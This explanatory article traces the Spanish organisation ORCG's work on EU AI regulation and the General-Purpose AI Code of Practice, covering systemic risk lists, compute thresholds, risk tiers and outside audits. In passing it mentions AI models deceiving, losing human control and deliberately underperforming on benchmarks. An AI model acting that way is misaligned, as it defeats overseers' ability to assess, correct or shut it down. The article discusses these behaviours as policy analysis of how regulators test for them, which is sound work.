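# Guillem Bas and ORCG's submissions on the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

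## How ORCG took part and what the public record shows

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) is a science-diplomacy organisation that began in February 2023 and works on global catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries. It covers advanced AI, biological threats and food supply in disasters such as a nuclear winter. ORCG says it connects decision-makers with experts and publishes evidence-based proposals. Guillem Bas is its AI policy lead, according to Bas's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where ORCG posts much of its news.

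In 2024 ORCG joined the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), a voluntary document that AI developers can follow to comply with part of the EU AI Act. No submission by ORCG or Bas appears to be public, so the contents of any submission, and Bas's share in writing it, are unknown.

### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies or other bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. Such models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many systems. Providers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source releases, and keep a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate systemic risk, the Act's term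 for large-scale risk specific to those models' high-impact capabilities. ORCG's interest in catastrophic risk relates mainly to this last duty.

The Code spells out these duties, which the Act states broadly. Thirteen independent experts wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, selected the experts and ran the process. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 with assessing systemic risk, Working Group 3 with technical ways to reduce it, and Working Group 4 with governance inside the companies.

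Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show its compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. In the preambles to the drafts, the chairs wrote that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

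The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

### Four rounds of written comments

Before any text of the Code existed, the AI Office held a consultation open to anyone with relevant expertise. The questions can be read in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the form completed by the Greek digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis. They covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review the Code later. The section on systemic risk asked how to classify, identify, assess and technically mitigate risks, and how providers should organise their own risk management. Respondents could also upload a document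 that followed the structure of the working groups. The AI Office planned to develop the first draft from these answers, so the consultation was arguably the best chance to influence the Code's overall shape.

Organisations that wanted to follow the whole process had to apply separately by 25 August 2024. The eligible applicants met online on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 attending, according to the European Commission's March 2025 page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Three drafts followed the meeting, each with a survey for participants and observers.

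| Round | Answers due | Responses | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before drafting | 18 September 2024 | 427 | Any stakeholder with relevant expertise |
| First draft, November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | Participants and observers |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | Participants and observers |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No figure in the chairs' count | Participants and observers |

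The chairs gave these counts in the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote it before the third survey closed, so the last row has a gap.

Each draft also led to meetings. Working groups discussed the second draft in the week of 13 January 2025 and the third in the week of 17 March, and participants could comment there or in writing. ORCG, a civil society organisation, was one of several hundred participants. Providers, which would have to apply the Code, took part in the working groups and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The chairs met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament as well.

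Written submissions to the first survey used a form, the European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), on which respondents rated each measure on a four-step scale from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it stood. They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a key performance indicator (KPI) for checking whether a provider had carried out the measure. The boxes on transparency and copyright allowed up to 2,000 characters each, while those on the classification and assessment of systemic risk allowed 500, or roughly 80 words. An organisation with a long argument about catastrophic risk would have had to split it into short pieces or attach it as a supporting document.

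Some of this effort had no lasting effect, whatever its quality. In November 2024 the AI Office asked for KPIs on many measures, and that December the chairs included sample KPIs in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In March 2025 they removed all of them and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The chairs had cautioned in the second draft that a suggestion they had adopted might not survive into the final Code, and that an unchanged passage might be one they had not reached yet. Comparing two consecutive drafts therefore gives only weak evidence of what a respondent achieved.

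The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. It has three separately authored chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.

### Which responses the public can see

The AI Office warned consultation respondents that it might publish their contributions and the names of their organisations, though its summary of the results would use aggregated data and quote no one directly. But it promised participants who answered the survey on the first draft that it would keep their responses confidential, under agreements in the process's rulebook, the Vademecum. The same promise presumably covered the two later surveys, which also went only to participants and observers.

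Some respondents released their own answers despite confidentiality. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its completed form for the first draft. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, published its comments on the second draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, announced its comments on the third and said it belonged to working groups 1, 2 and 4.

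### The evidence of ORCG's part

The information about ORCG's participation comes from ORCG itself. In a recap of its year, written by Bas and two others and posted on 18 December 2024, ORCG (2024) said it had taken part in "several working groups" of the Code and engaged there with other civil society organisations. It did not name the groups or describe any position it had taken. In a fuller version on Manifund, a fundraising platform, ORCG (2024) added that resources from Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had supported its work on drawing up the Code.

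Other funding for ORCG's AI work is less closely connected to the Code, or not connected at all. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $110,000 for ORCG's AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. That could include work on the Code, though Open Philanthropy did not mention it. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes a further $212,510 for a website about AI risk scenarios.

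ORCG posted the recap one day before the second draft appeared, so it can cover events only up to the first-draft survey. No similar statement exists for 2025. In an emergency appeal published on 30 April that year, which Bas again co-wrote, ORCG mentioned that it had secured funds for AI governance projects but did not mention the Code. The appeal was meant to raise at least $55,000 for work on other risks, so the omission means little. ORCG may well have stayed in the process until the end, but the public evidence neither confirms this nor counts against it.

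ORCG's publication lists contain no submission on the Code. *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas, 2024), posted nearly eight weeks after the consultation closed, lists six AI publications from that year in its appendix. They include a review of ways to classify AI risks and a report on European supercomputers, but no response to the consultation. The longer December list on Manifund, which includes press articles, infographics and conference talks, has no response to the consultation or the first survey. None of the 14 entries in the forum's archive of Bas's posts, dated between April 2023 and April 2025, is a submission on the Code.

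ORCG may have answered one or more survey rounds and kept its answers private, as the AI Office's terms led participants to expect, or it may have contributed only in meetings. These facts fit both explanations about equally well. Organisations in a working group could answer the surveys but did not have to, and the 354 responses from nearly 1,000 participants suggest that many did not. Those figures overstate how many organisations did not answer, because an organisation with several representatives could send only one response.

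The same rule would make it harder to credit Bas personally. Each organisation answered through a single point of contact, who collected the views of its working-group representatives and whose name went on the form, so even a complete ORCG response would not by itself show who wrote which comment. The Commission holds whatever ORCG sent. The public can request it under EU law on access to documents, though the Commission can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality.

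### ORCG's account of its earlier work on the AI Act

ORCG had been more open about its work on the Act itself. In early 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote, it published its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*. In it, ORCG welcomed the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including model evaluations and incident monitoring. It also said it was pleased to have contributed information towards a formula that scales a provider's obligations by specific criteria, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The retrospective came with a timeline and a selection of ORCG's papers, including a position paper for the final negotiations between the EU institutions and a proposal for defining highly capable AI.

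This is ORCG's own account. ORCG claimed only to have contributed information, not to have caused a provision, and it cited no legislator or official who credited it with the criterion. Readers can check the papers to see what ORCG asked for and when, but nothing equivalent is available for the Code.

### What would show influence on a draft

If an ORCG submission came to light and a later draft matched it, the match alone would not show that ORCG had caused the change. The submission would have to predate the change and contain a specific request, since general support for stronger risk assessment fits almost any revision. The drafters would also have to acknowledge the request as a reason for the change, or it would have to be clear that no other respondent had made the same request.

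These last two conditions are hard for anyone to meet. In the second and third drafts, the chairs thanked stakeholders collectively for feedback that had led to "substantial changes", but did not say which respondents had prompted which changes. To show that a request was unique, a researcher would need the other responses, which the AI Office promised to keep confidential at least for the first draft. Even if the request was unique, the chairs might have taken the idea from a provider workshop, a meeting with member states or the research literature, all of which they named as inputs.

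Credit for a change is hardest to assign when many groups asked for it. In March 2025 a group of civil society organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that the third draft had reduced the treatment of child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights to voluntary measures in an appendix. CAIDP separately complained that the same draft moved away from the protection of fundamental rights. If the chairs had then reversed course, neither CAIDP nor any single signatory of the letter could have claimed sole credit.

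ACM's Europe Technology Policy Committee came closer to meeting the test than ORCG can on public evidence. The committee had made 12 recommendations on the first draft, and in ACM's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025), dated 15 January, it counted eight as integrated in the second draft and identified the four that were not. Two of those four were requests to stop treating the automated use of models for AI research and development as a systemic risk, and to replace "deployment" with "release" where the drafters meant making a model available. The requests are specific and ACM made them before the second draft appeared, so readers can compare them with the text.

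The figure of eight is still ACM's own count, and a generous one. It includes a recommendation that technical and non-technical domain experts take part in evaluations, although ACM conceded that the second draft met this only indirectly and asked the chairs to make it explicit. It also includes ACM's call for alignment with bodies such as the UK and US AI safety institutes. The chairs had their own reason to look to these institutes, because they read Article 56 of the Act as requiring them to take international approaches into account, and they named the institutes' standards as an example. ACM may have prompted the new wording, but the chairs may have made the change anyway, and some of the 353 other responses to the first draft may also have asked for it.

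## Which systemic risks the Code should cover

Companies that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security must assess every risk on a short fixed list, for each model the chapter applies to. They must assess other risks only if they themselves conclude that the model poses them. If discrimination is not on the list, for example, a company can consider it, decide that it is not a systemic risk of the model, and assess it no further.

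Most of the argument over the list concerns the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A drafter who emphasises the wording on capabilities will list a few dangers that only very capable models create, while one who emphasises fundamental rights will want a longer list.

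### ORCG's adversarial and structural risks

ORCG has no public submission, so the best evidence of its views on the list comes from three works its staff published before the drafting began: a survey and a report from June 2023, and a journal article from 2024.

*A survey of concrete risks derived from Artificial Intelligence*, published under Bas's name on 8 June 2023, lists nine risks that ORCG wanted EU policymakers to consider when designing regulation and audits. ORCG staff reviewed the literature and collected the risks with four outside experts. The survey divides them into adversarial and structural risks. Adversarial risks come from the direct action of an agent, which can be a rogue group, a state or a misaligned AI system (one that acts competently but not as its developers intended). The three adversarial risks are cyberattacks, the development of strategic technologies such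 as biological weapons, and the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from wide or high-stakes deployment and have diffuse causes. These six are job losses, inequality, amplified bias, "epistemic insecurity" (people losing access to reliable information), faulty automation of critical processes, and optimisation for crude targets, as when a hospital turns away seriously ill patients to improve its performance figures.

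Earlier work had separated accidents from misuse. Bas merged them because a misaligned system and a malicious person could sometimes do harm in similar ways, such as by launching a cyberattack. Bas started with modest harms for which evidence already existed, assuming that policymakers would underrate anything that sounded speculative, and argued that the damage would grow as AI became more capable and more widely deployed. The survey left out some risks as too speculative or too limited, including emissions from training models and the loss of mental skills in people who depend on AI.

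A week later ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023), a longer report on how Spain could put the AI Act into practice. It used nearly the same scheme, but made crude optimisation part of the risk from automating critical decisions, which left three adversarial and five structural risks. The report also separated each adversarial threat from the agents who might carry it out (states, criminals and terrorists, and autonomous AI systems), because ORCG wanted audits to concentrate on harm from the systems themselves, and red teaming (tests in which people try to make a system do harm) to cover human misuse as well. It defended the structural category by arguing that focusing on the last step before a harm steers policy towards user guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty, when mass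 unemployment or a loss of trust in information may have no guilty party.

### What the review of 36 studies found

The journal article can be used to check how far other researchers shared these concerns. Bas Graells, Tinoco Devia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisión sistemática de taxonomías de riesgos asociados a la Inteligencia Artificial*, compared 36 published lists of AI risks. (Bas uses both surnames there.) In July 2023 they searched six databases for academic articles in English, published since 2010, that set out a comprehensive list. They screened 950 articles by title and abstract, skimmed the 68 that passed and kept 36. They dropped articles about a single discipline or a purely technical problem, and those that listed risks only to argue that people overestimate them.

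Of the 36, 27 sorted risks by threat, meaning the harm itself. Eleven or twelve (the article gives both figures) sorted them by origin, and two of the articles did both. The authors kept every category with at least five mentions, which gave thirteen threats:

| Threat | Articles out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Privacy; disinformation | 20 each |
| Manipulation | 19 |
| Unemployment; discrimination; disempowerment | 18 each |
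| Inequality | 15 |
| Surveillance | 14 |
| Militarisation; toxic content | 12 each |
| Environmental damage | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 |
| Strategic technologies, such as biological weapons | 8 |

The five origins were misalignment (10 mentions), malicious use (9), competitive pressure to cut corners on safety (7), accidents (6) and structural risks (5).

Bas Graells and colleagues thought the low position of cyberattacks and strategic technologies was a gap, because evidence was growing that existing models could help people design toxins or carry out attacks. They suggested that researchers find harms such as privacy violations easier to define, and noted that eight of the articles dealt only with language models. The second gap they found was that researchers had named possible causes of a catastrophe but had seldom described how one would unfold. Of the articles organised by origin, 73%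 mentioned catastrophic or existential risk in the title or abstract, compared with 15% of those organised by threat.

The counts make the first finding look stronger than it is. The search excluded titles with words beginning with "cyber" or "bio", and the authors acknowledged that the review could therefore understate risks that specialists discuss. The counts also measure how much attention a risk receives, not how severe it is, so the Code's drafters could not decide from them which risks to make compulsory. The counts do make ORCG's priorities clearer, since its staff thought security threats deserved more weight than they received in the academic literature.

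### Six risks in the first draft, five in the second

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked signatories to treat six risks as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control over powerful autonomous models; the automated use of models for AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation, including large-scale disinformation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may" identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale privacy infringements. The draft's chairs left open how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and asked for advice on which risks to add.

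The chairs also described the nature of systemic risks along eight dimensions, such as how fast a risk materialises and whether anyone intends it. One dimension was the actor behind the risk, who could be a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable. This is very close to ORCG's division, with the first four falling under adversarial risks and the last under structural risks. The second draft, published a month later, no longer included this dimension. In a third part of the taxonomy, the chairs grouped sources of risk into dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies such as deception, and the context in which people use a model.

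Some respondents thought the list already leaned too far towards hypothetical dangers. *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face's summary of its comments on the first draft, objected to an over-representation of "remote and speculative risks". The company, which hosts openly shared AI models, said that this focus followed some large developers' definitions, shut out smaller organisations and was unlikely to prevent harm effectively. Bas had anticipated part of this objection in 2023 by starting from existing evidence, but he still kept biological weapons and misaligned AI near the top. Evidence of early capability may justify a duty to test for a danger without showing that the danger is likely, and the Code's list mainly requires such testing.

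The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five risks by removing the separate entry for automated AI research. ACM's committee counted its request on this point as unmet, but the chairs had partly met it. They explained that a capability is not a risk in itself, but they kept automated research as an example under "loss of human oversight" (the new name for loss of control) and among the capabilities that providers had to examine.

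The manipulation risk became narrower. Its main examples were coordinated campaigns and election interference, and it did not mention misinformation separately. Discrimination stayed, but only where it was illegal and resulted from a model's own tendencies, not from deliberate misuse. The wording on the remaining risks became stronger, and when signatories looked for further systemic risks, they would now "commit to considering" privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images, among others.

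The chairs also published their criteria. Besides the legal definition, they considered whether harm could spread quickly, cascade or be irreversible, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. They wanted risks that major international frameworks recognised and that model providers could realistically assess. In a note beside the list, the AI Office said it might eventually move the list into its own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for companies that signed the Code and those that did not.

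### The third draft and fundamental rights

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed discrimination from the main list of risks, leaving cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy, intimate images and democratic processes. The chairs also required defined risk tiers only for the four main risks.

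The chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the removed risks, which they still called serious. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The argument is reasonable for discrimination, since a company can build a discriminatory hiring tool on a fairly weak model. But the chairs had given a good counterargument in the second draft, where they noted that one model can pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. Rules for each hiring tool do not require the model's provider to look for those patterns in the model.

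The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. Representatives of the co-legislators who had negotiated the Act also complained in writing to Virkkunen at the Commission that the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become entirely voluntary, which they said the negotiators had never intended.

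That description fits discrimination best, because the first two drafts had required assessing it. Privacy and intimate images had never been on the main list, so for them the loss was the second draft's firmer commitment. The description only partly fits democracy, because the definition of harmful manipulation no longer mentioned elections but could still cover an attempt to mislead voters.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives the critics some independent support. Its 13 categories, drawn from 86 papers, include structural discrimination and environmental harm as well as loss of control. The paper says it follows the Act's definition, but summarises it as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. This summary omits the condition about high-impact capabilities, which was the main basis for the chairs' case for a short list.

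### The final list

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the four risks and required signatories to assess them in every case. It defined loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its description of harmful manipulation again referred to democratic processes.

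They set out a procedure for all other risks. A signatory first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The examples include discrimination, privacy, intimate images and the concentration of power. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker praised the Code's list of dangerous capabilities and tendencies as the best of its kind.

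The procedure resolves only part of the critics' objection. Signatories must look for risks to fundamental rights, so the matter is no longer entirely voluntary. But one test for a systemic risk is still whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company can therefore decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk, for the same reason the chairs gave in March 2025.

### ORCG's categories in the four texts

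The table below shows how far the Code covers each category from the 2023 report on Spain. "Match" means the Code's main list covers the category. "Partial" means the main list covers only some of the category, or the category appears only among the further risks. "Absent" means the Code does not name the category.

| ORCG category | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
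| Cyberattacks | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Strategic technologies | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| User manipulation | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Misaligned AI | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Labour disruption | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Economic inequality | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Bias amplification | Match | Match | Partial | Partial |
| Epistemic insecurity | Match | Partial | Partial | Partial |
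| Automation of critical decisions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Some of these judgements are debatable. ORCG treated misaligned AI as a source of harm, while the Code lists loss of control, which can result from it, as a risk in its own right. ORCG's category of strategic technologies matches the Code only on CBRN weapons, because it also included autonomous weapons and the possibility that one actor monopolises a breakthrough such as nuclear fusion. The Act excludes military uses, which probably explains why the Code omits autonomous weapons. Labour disruption might fall under broad phrases such as "economic stability", but none of the texts mentions jobs.

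The lasting matches between ORCG's scheme and the Code are all adversarial risks, and they are weak evidence that ORCG influenced the Code. ORCG had noted that its three adversarial risks coincided with the "extreme risks" in a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and the chairs deliberately chose risks that international bodies already recognised. Among the structural risks, the Code moved away from ORCG's scheme on bias and epistemic insecurity but came slightly closer on inequality, where the report on Spain had warned that AI developers could concentrate wealth and power.

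## Risk assessment, transparency and governance

The four compulsory risks apply only to providers whose models the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. The Act identifies those models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, a criterion ORCG argued for in 2023. ORCG also published proposals on risk assessment, outside evaluation, incident reporting and responsibility inside companies. It wrote these proposals for the Act, before drafting of the Code began.

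### Which models face the strictest duties

Researchers measure training computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

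ORCG lowered its own proposed compute threshold during 2023. In the June report on Spain, six staff members, including Bas and Jaime Sevilla, proposed 10^25 FLOP, which by their estimate only GPT-4 had exceeded. Models above that threshold would face independent audits, red teaming and stricter risk management, and their developers would register them at least three months before selling them in the EU. In *RCG Position Paper*, addressed to the Act's negotiators in October, Bas (2023) suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which seven existing models exceeded.

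Bas explained the lower number in a research note from late 2023, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, arguing for caution because developers and users can make a finished model more capable with better prompts, extra tools or further training. But a threshold of 10^23 would have caught about twenty more models, including the open-source BLOOM, whose developers probably could not have afforded to meet the requirements. Bas saw the tiers partly as a way to spare small providers, and thought that limiting the scope to a handful of companies could justify stricter duties for those companies. The position paper made no exception for openly released frontier models, because developers can do little to stop the misuse of a model they have already published.

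Compute appealed to Bas because it correlates with performance and is fairly easy to check. An auditor can compare the compute a company reports with its budget, hardware logs and model size. Large computing clusters need space and electricity, and only a few companies supply the chips or rent out enough of them.

The Act's threshold therefore equals the one in ORCG's report on Spain but is ten times the one ORCG proposed to the negotiators. Bas had also advised against writing any number into the law, preferring a general definition that the Commission would make precise and update. The legislators included a number and gave the Commission power to change it. These differences make the number poor evidence of ORCG's influence.

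A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

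6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the Act's threshold and 36 times the one in the position paper. With the same number of parameters, the model would reach the Act's threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens.

The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, the top of the usual range that Bas gave. Together the chips would perform 6.4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and finish training in about 65 days. If the company's logs showed only 20 days of training, a regulator would have reason to ask questions. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that providers report both estimates.

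Google (2023) called compute thresholds unsuitable for determining risk because they ignore what a model produces. It preferred performance benchmarks and evaluations, which can take safety measures into account. It also proposed that the Commission work with industry and AI experts to establish a code of practice for the most advanced models. Bas agreed that some abilities track compute poorly, that a few get worse as models grow, and that a small specialised model for drug discovery can be dangerous at a fraction of the threshold. But Bas advised against using benchmarks yet, while leaving regulators free to add them later, because models soon reach the top scores, results are hard to compare, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. Compute is also known before release, so it works better as a way to choose which models to examine than as a measure of how dangerous they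 are.

The connection between compute and capability has weakened since then. Erben and colleagues pointed to models that use more compute to reason when they answer, training on text generated by other models, and refinement after the main training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this refinement.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Bas cited estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. At those rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 two years later, so a regulator that wanted to keep monitoring models with that capability would have to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited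 number. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, in which case the presumption would no longer apply to the invented model.

Sevilla and the study's three other authors thanked Bas for input and feedback. This link between ORCG's circle and the Commission's technical advice is better documented than any for the Code, although the study does not represent the Commission's position or show which comments came from Bas.

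### Estimating risk and deciding whether to accept it

In 2024 ORCG produced a conference poster called "A Framework for a Forecasting-Based AI Risk Assessment". ORCG's review of the year gives the title but doesn't describe the method, so its earlier papers are a better guide to what it wanted.

The position paper recommended borrowing techniques from other safety-critical industries. Providers could write scenarios, trace a possible accident back to its causes, or use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers. Safeguards would become stronger as risks became more severe or more uncertain. Bas also described "responsible scaling" policies, under which a company commits that, if a model acquires specified dangerous capabilities, it will pause development or deployment until its protections are good enough.

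In the report on Spain, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had identified two gaps in the Act's draft rules for high-risk systems. The draft told providers to deal with "known and foreseeable" risks but did not say how thoroughly they had to look for them, so a careless company could plead ignorance. It also required providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level without defining that level. The group proposed treating a risk as known if a reasonably diligent company would have found it, and using Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of the Act's requirements, to work out suitable practices.

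The Code addresses the first gap in some detail. Under the final chapter on safety and security, signatories identify a model's systemic risks before releasing it, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and assess the model again, or they do not release it. The analysis must include tests of the model, a description of how harm could occur, and an estimate of its likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a number, a position on a scale or a description in words.

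The Code addresses the second gap with risk tiers. A company must define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be a model that helps a novice carry out a known attack, and a higher one a model that breaks into well-defended networks by itself. The company describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and leaves a margin for error in case its tests have underestimated the model's abilities.

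Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, may draw on forecasts made with other companies, and must explain their assumptions. Forecasting also appears in the title of ORCG's poster. It is unclear from the title whether ORCG wanted forecasts of capabilities, accidents or something else, so we can conclude very little from the overlap.

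Probably the best objection to this arrangement comes from an article by four ORCG authors. In *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) examined the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act and warned that companies left to define their own duties might choose lax ones, because competition rewards spending less on precaution. The same incentive exists when a company writes its own tiers. The Code's safeguard is that the company has to justify its tiers to the AI Office, which can compare them with other providers'. That should expose an unusually weak set, but it would help less if the whole industry set its tiers too high.

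ORCG recognised that legislators had left so much to the companies because methods for auditing these models were still immature and the developers knew most about them. It suggested that the law set firm general duties and that later standards fill in the details, which is close to the current division between the Act and the Code. The idea was not unique to ORCG, since the Act already used standards in this way for high-risk systems.

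### Outside evaluation

ORCG was firmest about independent testing. In the report on Spain, its staff recommended outside audits for frontier models and stronger internal audits for other high-risk systems. The outside auditors would examine the developer's governance, the model and its applications, and would prioritize testing for dangerous capabilities and the model's tendency to use them. Most of this work would happen before release, and some of it during training.

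The authors proposed that specialised private organisations carry out the audits and report to AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and that the developer pay for them. To prevent leaks, auditors would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and work through an API (a controlled connection to the model) or on the developer's own hardware. The authors named Deloitte and PwC as suitable partners because of their capacity and experience. They also wanted more money for non-profit evaluators, which they thought might develop new tests more quickly.

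In the position paper, Bas asked for the law to explicitly require outside evaluation, with standardised tests that left little to the discretion of the auditor or the company. Evaluators would have to consider what a model could do after further training or as part of an autonomous agent, as well as in its raw form. The Parliament's draft mentioned evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" only as one example of a suitable method, and Bas and colleagues thought such vagueness could turn the draft's obligations into recommendations.

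The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories, in fairly open terms, to enabling meaningful assessment by independent experts before and after release. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required them to obtain an independent external assessment, including model testing, before putting a model on the market, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. It also required them to help outsiders explore the model for further risks after release.

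The final Code still requires outside testing before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already completed the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The final text is clearer than the first draft about when a company needs outside evaluators, but weaker than ORCG's proposal, which had no exception for models resembling earlier ones.

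Some in industry objected that the Act allows either internal or external testing, and asked the drafters to state that external testing was voluntary. They had a point about the Act, since its preamble mentions both. ORCG would presumably have replied, as it did in 2023, that companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. The exceptions partly meet the industry's concern, and the one for a failed search also allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators. That exception could become a loophole if companies offered evaluators too little time or access to make the work worthwhile.

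In a 2026 draft on its powers to evaluate models, the Commission specified that it could inspect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and hosting infrastructure, and have the same levels of access as a provider's employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, welcomed the draft because testing through an API alone cannot reveal some systemic risks. It also thought that clear wording would prevent long legal disputes, since the Act mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In 2023, ORCG had accepted API access for auditors as a way to protect confidential information, so the draft gave the regulator deeper access than ORCG had requested for auditors.

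### Incident reports and public information

Companies have an incentive to hide accidents, so the report on Spain proposed that authorities collect every serious incident in a database, remove the names of the companies involved, and publish annual reports on the patterns. The proposal drew on the AI Incident Database, run by the Partnership on AI, and similar systems in aviation and cybersecurity. The report also proposed a second database for risks that had not yet caused harm, because authorities should not rely on learning from accidents if one of them could be irreparable.

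The Code includes the reporting duty but no shared database of this kind. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within two days if their model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must also look for incidents themselves, for example in press reports and research papers. These deadlines help a regulator react to an emergency, but other developers learn from an incident only if the AI Office or the company shares the lessons with them. ORCG's database would have organised that sharing.

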